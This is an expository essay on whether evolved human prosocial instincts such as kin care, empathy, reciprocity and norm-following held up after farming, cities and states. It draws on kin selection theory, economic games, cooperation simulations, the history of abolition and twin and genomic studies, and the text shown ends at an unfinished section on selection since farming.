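# How Well Evolved Human Prosocial Instincts Held Up Under Rapid Environmental Change

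## What the question asks and what would answer it

Prosocial behaviour benefits others, and includes helping, sharing, caring, cooperating and refraining from harm. Much of the psychology behind it took shape while people lived in small groups of foragers, who hunted and gathered. Natural selection gave humans evolved dispositions, which are tendencies to feel, learn or act in certain ways that develop in nearly everyone. About 12,000 years ago some foragers began to farm. Most people now live in cities, under states, among far more strangers than any forager met. The question is whether the old dispositions kept producing prosocial behaviour in these conditions, or whether most of it came from culture and institutions, meaning organised sets of rules with means of enforcement, such as courts, churches and markets.

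### The dispositions at issue

Parental care is the oldest of these instincts. Birds and mammals that responded to hungry or cold young probably left more descendants than indifferent parents, and the primatologist Frans de Waal (2008) argues in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* that sensitivity to others' feelings began there. Humans later came to share the care of their young. Ape mothers keep their infants away from other adults, while among foragers such as the !Kung and the Hadza, grandmothers, sisters, fathers and friends all help with a child. *Our nature is nurture*, in Scientific American, summarises the argument of the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who dates this shared care to about two million years ago. A human mother who lacked help might abandon her newborn, so selection favoured babies who could read the adults around them and win them over. On Hrdy's account,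 such babies grew into empathetic adults.

De Waal's full definition of empathy consists of sharing another's emotional state, assessing the reasons for it, and taking the other's perspective. Many animals only share the emotional state, but some apes seem to do more. As evidence, *With a Little Help from a Friend* (de Waal, 2007) cites an experiment at a Ugandan sanctuary in which chimpanzees handed a person a stick that was out of the person's reach, whether or not they got a reward. Children of 18 months did the same. In two earlier experiments, chimpanzees had pursued their own gains and ignored a companion's. De Waal answers that experimenters can always create a situation in which apes, or people, attend only to themselves. That is a fair answer, but if helping depends that much on the situation, a change of environment could stop it.

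Reciprocity means helping those who have helped you or are likely to help you in return. The aversion to harming others has a parallel in monkeys. In two studies from 1964, monkeys refused to pull a chain that brought them food when it also gave a companion an electric shock. De Waal concedes that the monkeys may only have been avoiding their own distress at the sight. This ambiguity matters for humans because an aversion that depends on seeing and hearing pain does not protect victims who are out of sight.

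The remaining disposition is the learning and enforcing of norms, which are shared rules of conduct that people back with approval or punishment. Researchers disagree about which parts of it evolved. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* sets out the view that humans are predisposed to follow norms, and cites as evidence that children pick up local rules and that brain reward circuits become active when people comply. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that people genetically inherit only general learning processes found in many species, and acquire the specialised part, explicit reasoning about rules, from their culture. The dispute affects how to interpret people's behaviour in new conditions, because if norm learning is itself an evolved disposition, then good behaviour under a new law is partly a result of that disposition.

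### Kin selection

Care for relatives has the best-understood evolutionary explanation. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread even though it costs the helper offspring, because the relatives may carry copies of the same gene. The condition is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene through common descent. Costs and benefits are in expected offspring. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists them, r is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, and 1/8 for full cousins.

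Suppose a woman gives up one expected child of her own to help her sister, and the help lets her sister raise three more children. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up, so selection favours a gene for helping. If she gives the same help to a cousin, rb is only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against the gene. For selection to favour helping, the gain must be more than twice the helper's loss for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling, and eight times for a cousin.

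An animal can favour its relatives without doing this arithmetic or even recognising them. If it helps whoever lives nearby, it will mostly help kin as long as kin live nearby. Cuckoos exploit such a rule when they lay their eggs in other birds' nests. These rules of thumb can have different effects when the environment changes. Suppose that humans grow attached to the people they grew up with. In the ancestral environment, the range of conditions in which selection favoured the disposition, many of those people would have been relatives. In a city, the same disposition may lead people to grow attached to a schoolfriend or an adopted child. A biologist would call that a mismatch because the disposition no longer serves its former function, even though the friend and the child are no worse off.

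### Why a feeling evolved and what it now moves people to do

De Waal, like most biologists, separates the ultimate cause of a behaviour from its proximate cause. The ultimate cause is the effect on survival and reproduction that led selection to favour the behaviour. The proximate cause is the trigger and mechanism at work now, which in a person may be a pang of pity. De Waal compares this to sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring, although animals presumably don't know that and humans often have sex without wanting children. Pity may likewise have spread because it directed help to kin and to partners who helped in return, without the person who feels it having any such benefit in mind.

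Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that past conditions explain the design of a disposition, and that present behaviour serves reproduction only to the extent that present conditions happen to resemble past ones. They were criticising colleagues who treated people as trying to maximise their fitness (their genetic contribution to later generations) in whatever circumstances they find themselves. In their view, this confuses a result of natural selection with a goal that people have.

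Birth rates have since become a large-scale example of this, as people with unprecedented means to raise children are having few of them. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 births per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is now probably below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself.

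Having few children could still maximise fitness if those children, being better placed, left more grandchildren. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this on some 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, following their descendants to 2009. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes, and part of the advantage lasted for two further generations. The advantage did not lead to more descendants, so the parents had in effect given up some reproduction to raise their children's standing.

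Falling birth rates are evidence against the idea that people maximise reproduction, but not evidence that people have become less kind. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes the shift to small families as a move from many births, high mortality and little parental investment in each child to few births, low mortality and a great deal of investment. A couple who spend twenty years raising an only child may be excellent parents even though they have not maximised their number of offspring. The wish to have children may be part of the parental disposition, and that part may have weakened, but prosocial behaviour concerns how people treat others who exist, and a fall in births leaves nobody uncared for. Devotion to an only child also doesn't show how the parents treat strangers.

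### How fast the conditions changed

*Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimated an average human generation of 26.9 years from the pattern of mutations in present-day genomes. The table uses that average to convert the dates of the main changes into generations. The dates are rounded and mark the earliest known cases.

| Change | Years ago | Generations ago |
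|---|---|---|
| Farming | 12,000 | 450 |
| Cities | 5,500 | 200 |
| States | 5,000 | 190 |
| Industry | 250 | 9 |
| Electric telegraph | 180 | 7 |
| Internet in ordinary homes | 30 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues covered 250,000 years, or more than 9,000 generations. Farming takes up roughly the last twentieth of those generations, and much less for the many peoples who adopted it late or never. Selection can change a population noticeably in 450 generations, as it did when many adults gained the ability to digest milk, but it can do far less in nine. Culture can change faster. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared measured rates of change in human technologies with those in animal bodies, and found that the technologies changed faster per generation over every span of time.

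### The rival answers and what each predicts

One answer is that the dispositions carried over largely by themselves. On this view, city dwellers love their children, wince at an injury and return favours for the same reasons foragers did, and laws mostly require what they would do anyway. If so, prosocial behaviour should be similar in societies with very different institutions. It should also appear early in childhood, before much teaching, survive the collapse of a government, and change little when the rules change.

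If prosocial behavior depended mostly on culture and institutions rather than instinct, the data should show wide differences between genetically similar populations, newcomers adopting local habits, and large shifts in behavior within a generation or two of a change in norms or law enforcement. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a study of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. Researchers followed people as they moved from camp to camp and measured how much they gave to a common pot in an experimental game. The camps continued to differ despite this mixing, which is hard to explain if each person's generosity is fixed. Because the Hadza are foragers, the case is also a reason not to assume that culture arrived with farming.

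A genetic answer is that selection altered the dispositions themselves after farming began. States that executed violent men might have made later generations milder. Hrdy speculates that if children no longer depend on winning over a group of carers, the genes behind empathy could dwindle, as eyesight did in cave fish. In either case, gene frequencies should have shifted more than chance would produce. Differences between populations should follow their ancestors' history and persist in children adopted by families elsewhere. The change should also be slow, so a fall in violence within fifty years cannot be genetic evolution.

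The last answer is that institutions work by engaging evolved dispositions. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* models how this might happen within a family. Group members reward one another for generosity towards their mutual kin, and high levels of altruism can then evolve even where relatedness (r) is too low for Hamilton's rule alone to support it. The norm strengthens an existing family feeling. If the same idea applies to courts, armies or charities, change should be fast but uneven. Institutions that draw on loyalty, concern for reputation or sympathy for someone visibly suffering should succeed with little effort, while those that conflict with such feelings should need constant enforcement or fail.

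This answer is hard to tell apart from the purely cultural one, because both predict that behaviour will change quickly when institutions do. The useful evidence comes from failures. If some arrangements keep breaking down in the same way wherever people try them, something in the people is resisting. Each answer may also be right about different behaviours. Parental love could have carried over almost unaided, while restraint towards strangers may depend heavily on institutions.

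### Three tests that people confuse

Saying that a disposition "held up" can mean that it still develops in nearly everyone, that it still guides what people do, or that people now suffer less harm overall. One of these being true does not imply that the others are.

Hrdy's more immediate worry, ahead of the one about cave fish, is that children who receive poor care may never fully express an innate capacity for caring, even without any change in their genes. Testing this requires studies of children and of adult feelings in many settings. Violent death rates (killings per 100,000 people per year) cannot settle it.

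Prosocial instincts can develop normally and still fail to guide behavior. A commuter may feel pity at a stranger's distress but walk on, because others are nearby or because no norm marks the stranger as anyone's responsibility. To detect this failure, researchers have to observe what people do when helping requires some sacrifice, rather than rely on how compassionate people say they feel.

Total harm depends on more than people's dispositions. Better surgery lowers the homicide rate by saving stabbing victims, without making anyone gentler, and police can lower it by making violence risky. Conversely, soldiers who are tender with their families and loyal to their comrades can kill on an enormous scale. Their care for others has developed and guides them, but parochialism, the habit of treating one's own group better than outsiders, confines it to their own side. A rise or fall in killing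 is therefore weak evidence of a change in human dispositions.

### No society without culture

No known people live without norms and institutions, so the cleanest comparison, between people who have them and people who don't, is impossible. Living foragers have norms too, and they are not a preserved sample of the past. Wang and colleagues caution that they differ substantially from one another and from past societies. Infants come closer to a state before culture, but they survive only because adults look after them in some customary way, and a child of 18 months who hands over a dropped object has already been smiled at and scolded for a year and a half. Chimpanzees lack human norms, but humans have evolved separately from them for several million years.

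Researchers therefore compare cultures or look for natural experiments, in which an event or a border changes one condition, such as law enforcement, for otherwise similar people. These comparisons can measure the effect of a particular institution, but not how much prosocial behaviour would remain without any institutions or customs. Even a behaviour found in every known society might come from a custom that all of them share, such as teaching children not to hit babies.

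## What evolutionary theory predicts for large societies of strangers

Hamilton's rule does not predict that people will help strangers, because relatedness is close to zero, and reciprocity does not predict it if the two people will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity can explain help that earns the helper a good reputation among onlookers, but it does not apply where nobody is watching. People still help strangers. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter abroad, in a restaurant she will never visit again. The waiter is not related to her and will have no chance to repay her, and nobody she knows will hear about the tip.

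Economists study the puzzle with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe a version in which anonymous strangers play only once and one moves first. If both cooperate, each earns 5, and if both defect, each earns 2. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other nothing. A second player who has seen the first cooperate can therefore defect and earn 7 instead of 5 at no risk. In experiments that also allowed intermediate amounts, between 40 and 60 per cent of second players typically gave more the more they had received, and often a similar share gave nothing whatever the first player did. Fehr and Henrich use the term strong reciprocity for a willingness to reward fair treatment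 and punish unfair treatment at one's own expense, with nothing to gain. A theory has to explain why some people show it and many don't.

### Minds built for small groups

According to the mismatch account of cooperation, generosity toward strangers is a by-product of feelings that evolved in small groups. On this account, people lived in such groups for most of human history, and nearly everyone they dealt with was a relative or someone they would see again. Others would also hear how they had behaved, so help was usually repaid in some form. Selection could then favour feelings that prompt people to help, such as sympathy and guilt, without adding a reliable check on whether a particular person could ever repay. People still have these feelings in a foreign restaurant, where no repayment can follow.

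In *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, Burnham and Johnson (2005) argue that strong reciprocity is maladaptive because it leaves the helper with fewer offspring on average, and that it was produced by selection among individuals, not groups. In *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) list the usual examples of other tendencies that suited the ancestral environment better than the modern one. People develop phobias of snakes more readily than of cars, and they overeat sugar and fat, which used to be scarce.

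Supporters of this account also distrust what the games seem to show. Players typically sit at computers in a university laboratory and know one another only as "Player 1" or "Player 2". Price (2008), in *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation*, argues that a choice that loses money there might have lost nothing in the settings where foragers cooperated. Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, conclude that the results show the limits of common economic and biological models of the mind.

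If the mismatch account is right, people who move to a city should remain kind to strangers, because a face or a voice triggers kind feelings without any calculation of future returns. Selection should then gradually remove this kindness, since people who help strangers less leave more descendants. But only about nine generations have passed since industry began, which is little time for such a change.

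### Whom foragers lived with

Foragers lived mostly among people who were not their relatives. *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies Show Unique Human Social Structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) analysed who lived with whom in 32 present-day foraging societies, 5,067 people in all. The average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, most of them genetically unrelated to that person. Parents, children and siblings generally made up less than a tenth of the band, or fewer than three adults. Either sons or daughters might leave home, and grown brothers and sisters often lived in the same band.

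In a band made up mostly of non-relatives, people who followed a rule like "help whoever lives nearby" would have given most of their help to people outside their family. Kin selection alone would not have supported that rule, so kindness to strangers is unlikely to be a misdirected instinct to help family. City life also looks like less of a break with the past, because humans were cooperating with non-relatives long before they farmed.

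Unrelated band members still knew one another, however. They hunted and ate together, and in-laws had an interest in the same children. Hill and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't refute the part of the mismatch account that depends on reciprocity and reputation. That part would be wrong only if foragers also often dealt with people they did not expect to see again.

### The evidence that foragers met strangers

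Fehr and Henrich argue that ancestral humans encountered strangers. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, an adult with grown children had around 24 partners in hxaro, a system of long-term exchange. In hard times a family might walk 200 kilometres to stay with a partner, sharing water and meat with everyone else in that camp. During a drought in 1952, seven groups converged on a waterhole that many of them had not used in living memory. Australian foragers had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers into camp, and usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

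If such meetings were common, selection should have favoured people who could distinguish a lasting partner from a passer-by. Fehr and Henrich give a formula for the point at which cooperation starts to pay. The chance that each meeting will lead to another must exceed

t / (c − d + t)

where c is what each player earns when both cooperate, d is what each earns when both defect, and t is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. In the game above, c is 5, d is 2 and t is 2, so the chance must exceed 2/5, or 0.4. If hunger raised the gain from cheating to 20, it would have to exceed 20/23, or about 0.87. Foragers would have met people on both sides of such thresholds. Someone who had evolved to defect when the chance was 0.3 should have no trouble defecting when it is zero.

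Experiments confirm that people distinguish between partners they will meet again and those they will not. In games where players contributed to a common fund and could punish one another, those who stayed in the same group contributed 95 per cent of their money, against 60 to 70 per cent among those who met only once. Raising the cost of rewards and punishments fivefold made players use both less from the start. After another set of games, 96 per cent of 120 subjects said they had believed that their partners were new each time and would not learn their identity. Fehr and Henrich add that other primates also live in small groups with repeated contact, yet show nothing like strong reciprocity. Zoo animals in unnaturally large groups do not start to treat strangers as old partners either.

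These findings rule out any version of the mismatch account in which people cannot tell a single meeting from a lasting relationship. People give less when they know they will not meet again, but 60 to 70 per cent is still far above zero. Fehr and Henrich infer that strong reciprocity must have been adaptive in itself. Evolutionary psychologists later offered another explanation for why people still give.

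### Generosity as a bet

Nobody can be certain that a meeting is the last. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, point out that a person who has to guess can mistakenly help someone who never reappears, which wastes a single favour, or refuse someone who would have become a partner for years.

Suppose that a first favour to a stranger leaves the helper 1 unit worse off. If the two meet again, they will exchange favours five more times, and each exchange will leave each of them 2 units better off, so the partnership is worth 10 units to each. Refusing the first favour rules out the partnership. If p is the chance of meeting again, helping is worthwhile when p × 10 is greater than 1, or when p exceeds 0.1. A person should therefore help if she is 85 per cent sure that she will never see the stranger again,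 but not if she is 95 per cent sure. This assumes that the stranger will return the favour. If only half of strangers do, the threshold doubles to 0.2.

Delton and colleagues tested whether selection would produce such a bias. They simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations and paired the agents at random for either a single round or repeated rounds. Each agent received an imperfect cue about which kind of pair it was in and used the laws of probability to decide which was more likely. It also inherited a probability of cooperating when it concluded that there would be only one round, which was close to zero in the first generation. Cooperators played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, while defectors always defected.

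In one set of simulation runs, half the pairs met repeatedly, and a favour gave the recipient three times what the giver gave up. An agent that concluded it would meet its partner only once was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Even after reaching that conclusion, agents evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when repeated partnerships averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. When better cues reduced the error rate to 7 per cent, agents that reached the same conclusion still cooperated 47 per cent of the time with partnerships averaging ten rounds.

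An equation in the paper's supplement explains why. Written more simply, it has an agent gain by helping in an apparently single meeting if

p × q × (n − 1) × (b − c) > c

Here p is the chance that the meeting is the start of a series, and q is the chance that the partner cooperates if it is. The average series has n rounds, and b and c are now the benefit and cost of one favour. Suppose p is 0.16, n is 10, b is 3 and c is 1, and other agents cooperate only when they think the pair is a repeated one, which makes q about 0.84. The left side is then 0.16 × 0.84 × 9 × 2, or about 2.4, well above the cost of 1. With five rounds it is about 1.1, so helping has only a slight advantage.

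This answers much of Fehr and Henrich's case. Delton and colleagues' agents can tell single from repeated meetings, but they help even when a meeting seems to be a single one because that judgement can be wrong. A subject may sincerely tell an experimenter that he believed a game was anonymous while his feelings follow an older rule about how often such beliefs are wrong. The equation may also explain why other primates differ. Where animals exchange few valuable favours, n and b are small, so helping brings no net benefit.

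The biologists McNally and Tanner objected that the simulations allowed only two extreme strategies. An agent that refused at first but cooperated later could restore the partnership, so an early refusal would do less damage than Delton and colleagues assumed. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues accept that this possibility might weaken selection for generosity but maintain that it would not reverse it. They also note that people are often generous on the first move, which a strategy of refusing first cannot explain.

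A more serious limit is that misplaced trust did little harm in the simulations. An agent that helped a cheat lost one unit, against a baseline fitness of ten. A forager who welcomed a raiding party could lose his life, and wrongly trusting strangers would then be worse than wrongly turning them away. The simulations therefore give good reason to expect people to do small favours for strangers, such as tipping or giving directions, but not to take large risks for them. The two sides disagree less about small favours than the tone of the debate suggests.

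Delton and colleagues found that generosity benefited the generous on average in the environment where it evolved, even counting their mistakes, so it was not a mismatch there. It could become one in a city where nearly every encounter happens only once. In simulations where nine pairs in ten met only once and agents sometimes defected by accident, cooperation fell substantially. But people in cities may have other ways to benefit from kindness. Raihani and Bshary suggest that a small favour can test whether a stranger would make a good partner. Strangers can also turn a single meeting into a repeated game by dividing a risky exchange into small steps, each continuing only if the other does. A buyer and a seller can do this in a market, but it is impossible in a game that allows each player only one move.

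### Competition between groups

Fehr and Henrich prefer the explanation that helping one's group is advantageous because groups compete. A generous person may do worse than a selfish neighbour, but a group of generous people may survive a war or famine that destroys a selfish group. Competition between groups selects among customs more effectively than among genes, because people who move between groups keep the genetic differences small but tend to adopt the customs of the group they join. This selection among customs is called cultural group selection.

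The theory also has to explain how a generous custom survives inside a group, where free riders would do better. Henrich and Boyd proposed that a custom of cooperating and punishing those who don't can remain stable once it is common if people have even a slight tendency to copy the majority. Punishing is also a small burden when nearly everyone cooperates, because it requires a sacrifice only when somebody defects, whereas cooperating requires one every time. In simulations by Boyd and three colleagues, competition between groups could therefore sustain cooperation in large groups, but only if members punished defectors. Once such customs spread, people prone to breaking them would suffer for it, and selection within the group would favour genes for a more cooperative temperament.

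The economist Herbert Gintis offered a related model that accounts for the selfish players. When a group is close to extinction, its members are unlikely to have the chance to repay one another, so ordinary reciprocity fails just when the group most needs cooperation. Groups with many strong reciprocators survive such crises more often, but selfish members do better within each group. These two pressures can balance, so that both types persist permanently.

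Critics doubt several steps in the argument for cultural group selection. Raihani and Bshary cite models in which non-conformists outcompete conformists, and evidence that people copy others selectively. Behavior in experimental games can differ about as much within one culture as between societies, so the differences between societies may not be the variation that cultural group selection requires. The theory also predicts kindness to members of one's own group and indifference or hostility to others, so its supporters must explain why laboratory players treat an unknown person as one of their own.

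Krasnow and Delton argue that even punishment in groups can evolve without group selection. Earlier models divided agents into punishers and non-punishers, and the punishers lost out because others left the work to them. Later simulations let agents vary in how willing they were to punish, and a modest willingness evolved in groups of up to 25, the size of a forager band. These simulations do not explain how thousands of strangers come to enforce a common rule. Delton and colleagues do not claim that reciprocity explains all human cooperation, so the theories can be partly combined. Reciprocity under uncertainty can explain a basic level of generosity, and cultural group selection can explain why societies differ in what they add to it.

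### Tribal instincts and the institutions around them

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd applied their tribal instincts hypothesis to states. They proposed that many generations of life under group norms gave humans social dispositions beyond family feeling and reciprocity, including shame at breaking a local rule and loyalty to others who shared their language and customs. These tribes were already too large for everyone to know everyone else. Fehr and Henrich estimate that forager language groups have at least a few thousand people, and say that populations of 10,000 to 15,000 are not uncommon.

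A state has to organise far more people than that, and it imposes ranks and commands that mobile foragers seldom accepted. Richerson and Boyd argue that successful institutions work around the old psychology instead of replacing it. An army divides its soldiers into small units whose members know one another, then links the units through a chain of officers. Flags, ceremonies and a standard language encourage millions of people to regard themselves as one tribe. Force can secure some of the cooperation that these methods don't, but it is expensive and breeds resentment. People contribute more willingly to institutions they consider fair.

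The hypothesis predicts that large societies should have trouble where loyalty to a small group conflicts with duty to a larger institution. An official who gives jobs to his cousins, or a regiment that protects its own criminals, is acting on a loyalty that the institution either relies on or has to suppress. Rulers and churches may also try to weaken a competing loyalty, as some researchers believe the medieval Western Church did when it banned marriage between cousins. The hypothesis also predicts that people should obey a remote authority more reluctantly than a local one, and that cooperation should tend to split along lines of language or religion when a state weakens. Pure self-interest would also make people obey less when enforcement fails, so the pattern of the splits would distinguish the two explanations.

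### Concern for outsiders

Even a very large tribe has outsiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that a morality that evolved for cooperation within groups cannot explain some of the greatest moral changes of recent centuries. Evolved parochialism does not predict the British campaign against the slave trade, whose members had little to hope or fear from the Africans whose freedom they sought. Nor does it predict the idea of human rights, which goes further by giving every person a claim regardless of group or usefulness.

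Buchanan and Powell's own explanation is that moral psychology is flexible. Signs of danger from outsiders, such as raids, infection or competition for scarce food, lead people to develop a parochial morality. In safer and richer conditions, they can develop a more inclusive one, and are freer to reason about their norms and notice when a rule excludes somebody for no good reason. On this view, evolution sets no fixed limit to moral concern, but hardship or fear can narrow it again.

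Abolition supports the argument only if Britain sacrificed something for outsiders. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer suited the British economy. Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, which would make the ban costly. British taxpayers did pay for the freedom of outsiders when Parliament legislated in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Parliament granted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

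Evolutionary theory may be able to explain even a real sacrifice. From 1787, Josiah Wedgwood's pottery produced the abolition campaign's emblem, a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The campaigners used the language of kinship to direct sympathy towards someone their supporters would never meet. A picture of a stranger can trigger a feeling that evolved among familiar people, as the mismatch account predicts. Abolition is therefore evidence against the claim that evolution fixed who belongs to "us", but not against the claim that evolved sympathy moved the campaigners. Neither sympathy nor parochialism explains why a mass movement arose in Britain in the 1780s, after thousands of years of slavery. Explaining that requires an account of the churches, newspapers and petitions through which Britons organised.

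Buchanan and Powell may also begin by overstating how parochial foragers were. The hxaro visitors and the Australian rituals of admission show that people had peaceful ways of dealing with outsiders long before anyone declared universal rights, though a stranger who got the ritual wrong might die.

The proposed link between safety and wider concern fits the history loosely. Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, during the war with Napoleon, and the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the deadliest war in history. Buchanan and Powell could reply that Britain was rich and had escaped invasion, and that the declaration came after the fighting had stopped. But the Roman Empire was also rich, and its centre was secure for long periods, yet no movement to abolish slavery arose there.

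## Genetic evidence on prosocial traits and their stability

Most theories of generosity assume that people today are born with much the same dispositions as the foragers in whom they evolved. Geneticists can test parts of this assumption. Studies of twins and of living people's genomes show how closely differences in empathy or trust are associated with genetic differences. Selection can change a trait only if such genetic differences exist. DNA from ancient skeletons shows which genetic variants have become more or less common since farming began.

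### How twin studies work

Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and share virtually all their DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other in generosity more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. The simplest calculation is

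h² = 2 × (i − f)

where i is the correlation between identical twins, f is the correlation between fraternal twins, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences. The difference is doubled because fraternal twins already share half of the relevant variants.

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.25. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.40. Researchers attribute the remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation to the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children of the same home alike. The last 0.55 of the variation comes from measurement error and everything that makes even identical twins differ, such as an illness or a different set of friends.

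The twin method assumes that the surroundings that affect a trait are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts some of the effect of that treatment as genetic. When people marry partners who resemble them, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula underestimates the genetic contribution.

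Twin studies do not always find a genetic influence. In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) tested how well 344 Israeli seven-year-old twins (59 identical and 113 fraternal pairs) recognised emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, so the resemblance within pairs seemed to come from their homes. However, the study had so few identical pairs that it could easily have missed a modest genetic influence. An earlier study of ten-year-olds had found substantial heritability for recognising facial expressions.

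### Empathy and fairness in twins

Psychologists distinguish emotional empathy, sharing another person's feeling, from cognitive empathy, working out what the other person feels or thinks. An early meta-analysis that did not report the two separately put the heritability of empathy at 35 per cent and found a negligible effect of the shared environment, according to *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*. Abramson and colleagues (2020) later separated them in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* and found heritability of about 48 per cent for emotional empathy and 27 per cent for cognitive empathy. The shared environment accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in cognitive empathy and had no detectable effect on emotional empathy.

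Families may have more influence on how well children understand other people's feelings than on how strongly they share them. But in many studies of young children, a parent rates both twins, and a parent who sees identical twins as a matching pair may exaggerate their similarity. Experimental games avoid this problem because each twin makes decisions about real money.

In the trust game, one player decides how much of a sum to send to another. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Cesarini and colleagues (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, ran the game with twins in Sweden and the United States. Heritability for the amount sent was about 20 per cent in Sweden and 10 per cent in the United States, and for the amount returned it was 17 or 18 per cent in both countries. In the ultimatum game, one player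 proposes how to divide a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, estimated that genes accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in the offers that Swedish twins refused. Refusing a low offer is a form of the strong reciprocity that Fehr and Henrich described, because the refuser gives up money to punish unfairness.

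The low heritability estimates for trust may understate the influence of genes, because a single decision is a poor measure of a lasting temperament. The same person might send a different amount next week. Such fluctuations make identical twins' choices less alike, which lowers the estimate. The twin studies establish that people vary genetically in prosocial traits, but the exact percentages depend heavily on how the researchers measured each trait.

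### Heritability and the dispositions that everyone shares

Heritability describes differences between people, so it can't show whether genes produce a trait that everyone shares. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero, since people with fewer have usually lost one in an accident. If every parent were equally inclined to comfort a crying baby, the heritability of that inclination would be zero or undefined, even if it were entirely a product of natural selection. Strong selection can reduce heritability by eliminating less successful genetic variants.

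A heritability of 48 per cent for emotional empathy means that genetic differences account for 48 per cent of the variation between people in the population studied, not that 48 per cent of a person's empathy comes from genes and the rest from upbringing. It doesn't limit how far a society's average empathy could rise or fall. Height is highly heritable, but Europeans grew much taller over the last century and a half as food and health improved. Taller parents still tended to have taller children as the average rose.

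Culture can also change heritability, as Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022) explain in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*. In a hypothetical society where genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in helpfulness and environmental differences contribute 6, heritability is 4/10, or 40 per cent. If the government then sends all children to similar schools, and this reduces the environmental variation to 2 units, heritability rises to 4/6, or 67 per cent, although nobody's genes have changed. A custom can also hide genetic differences. If everyone must give a fixed share of a hunt to the camp, a generous temperament makes little difference to what people give, so the heritability of giving is low, but temperament matters more once the rule lapses.

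Most twin studies come from rich countries with compulsory schooling and functioning courts. Their heritability estimates may not apply to a forager camp or a medieval village, where the environments and their effects on behaviour were different. The same problem affects any attempt to calculate past evolution from modern heritability estimates.

### Genome-wide studies of living people

Researchers look for the genetic variants involved with genome-wide association studies, since twin studies do not identify them. These studies test millions of points where people's DNA commonly differs to see whether people with one version, or allele, score higher on a trait than people with the other. Because so many tests produce some matches by chance, researchers count a result only if it passes a very strict threshold.

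In *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, Warrier and colleagues (2018) studied 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe who had completed a questionnaire called the Empathy Quotient. No single genetic variant passed the threshold for statistical significance, though one came close. Common variants together accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Women scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than men, but the genetic influences were much the same in both sexes.

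Weight and Harpending (2016), in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, argue that estimates from measured DNA have made many criticisms of twin studies moot. For empathy, however, the genomic estimate of 11 per cent is about two-fifths of the twin estimate for cognitive empathy and less than a quarter of the one for emotional empathy. Some of this gap is expected, because these genomic estimates largely miss rare variants and a questionnaire measures only how empathetic people believe themselves to be. The twin estimates may also be too high, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

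Later research on antisocial behaviour had similar difficulties. Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) combined data on more than 85,000 people and found a significant association in one gene, FOXP2, which is better known for its role in speech. Thousands of variants each appear to have a tiny effect on such traits. Selection could still shift the average by making many of these variants slightly more or less common at once, but the change in any one of them would be very hard to detect.

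### Selection since the start of farming

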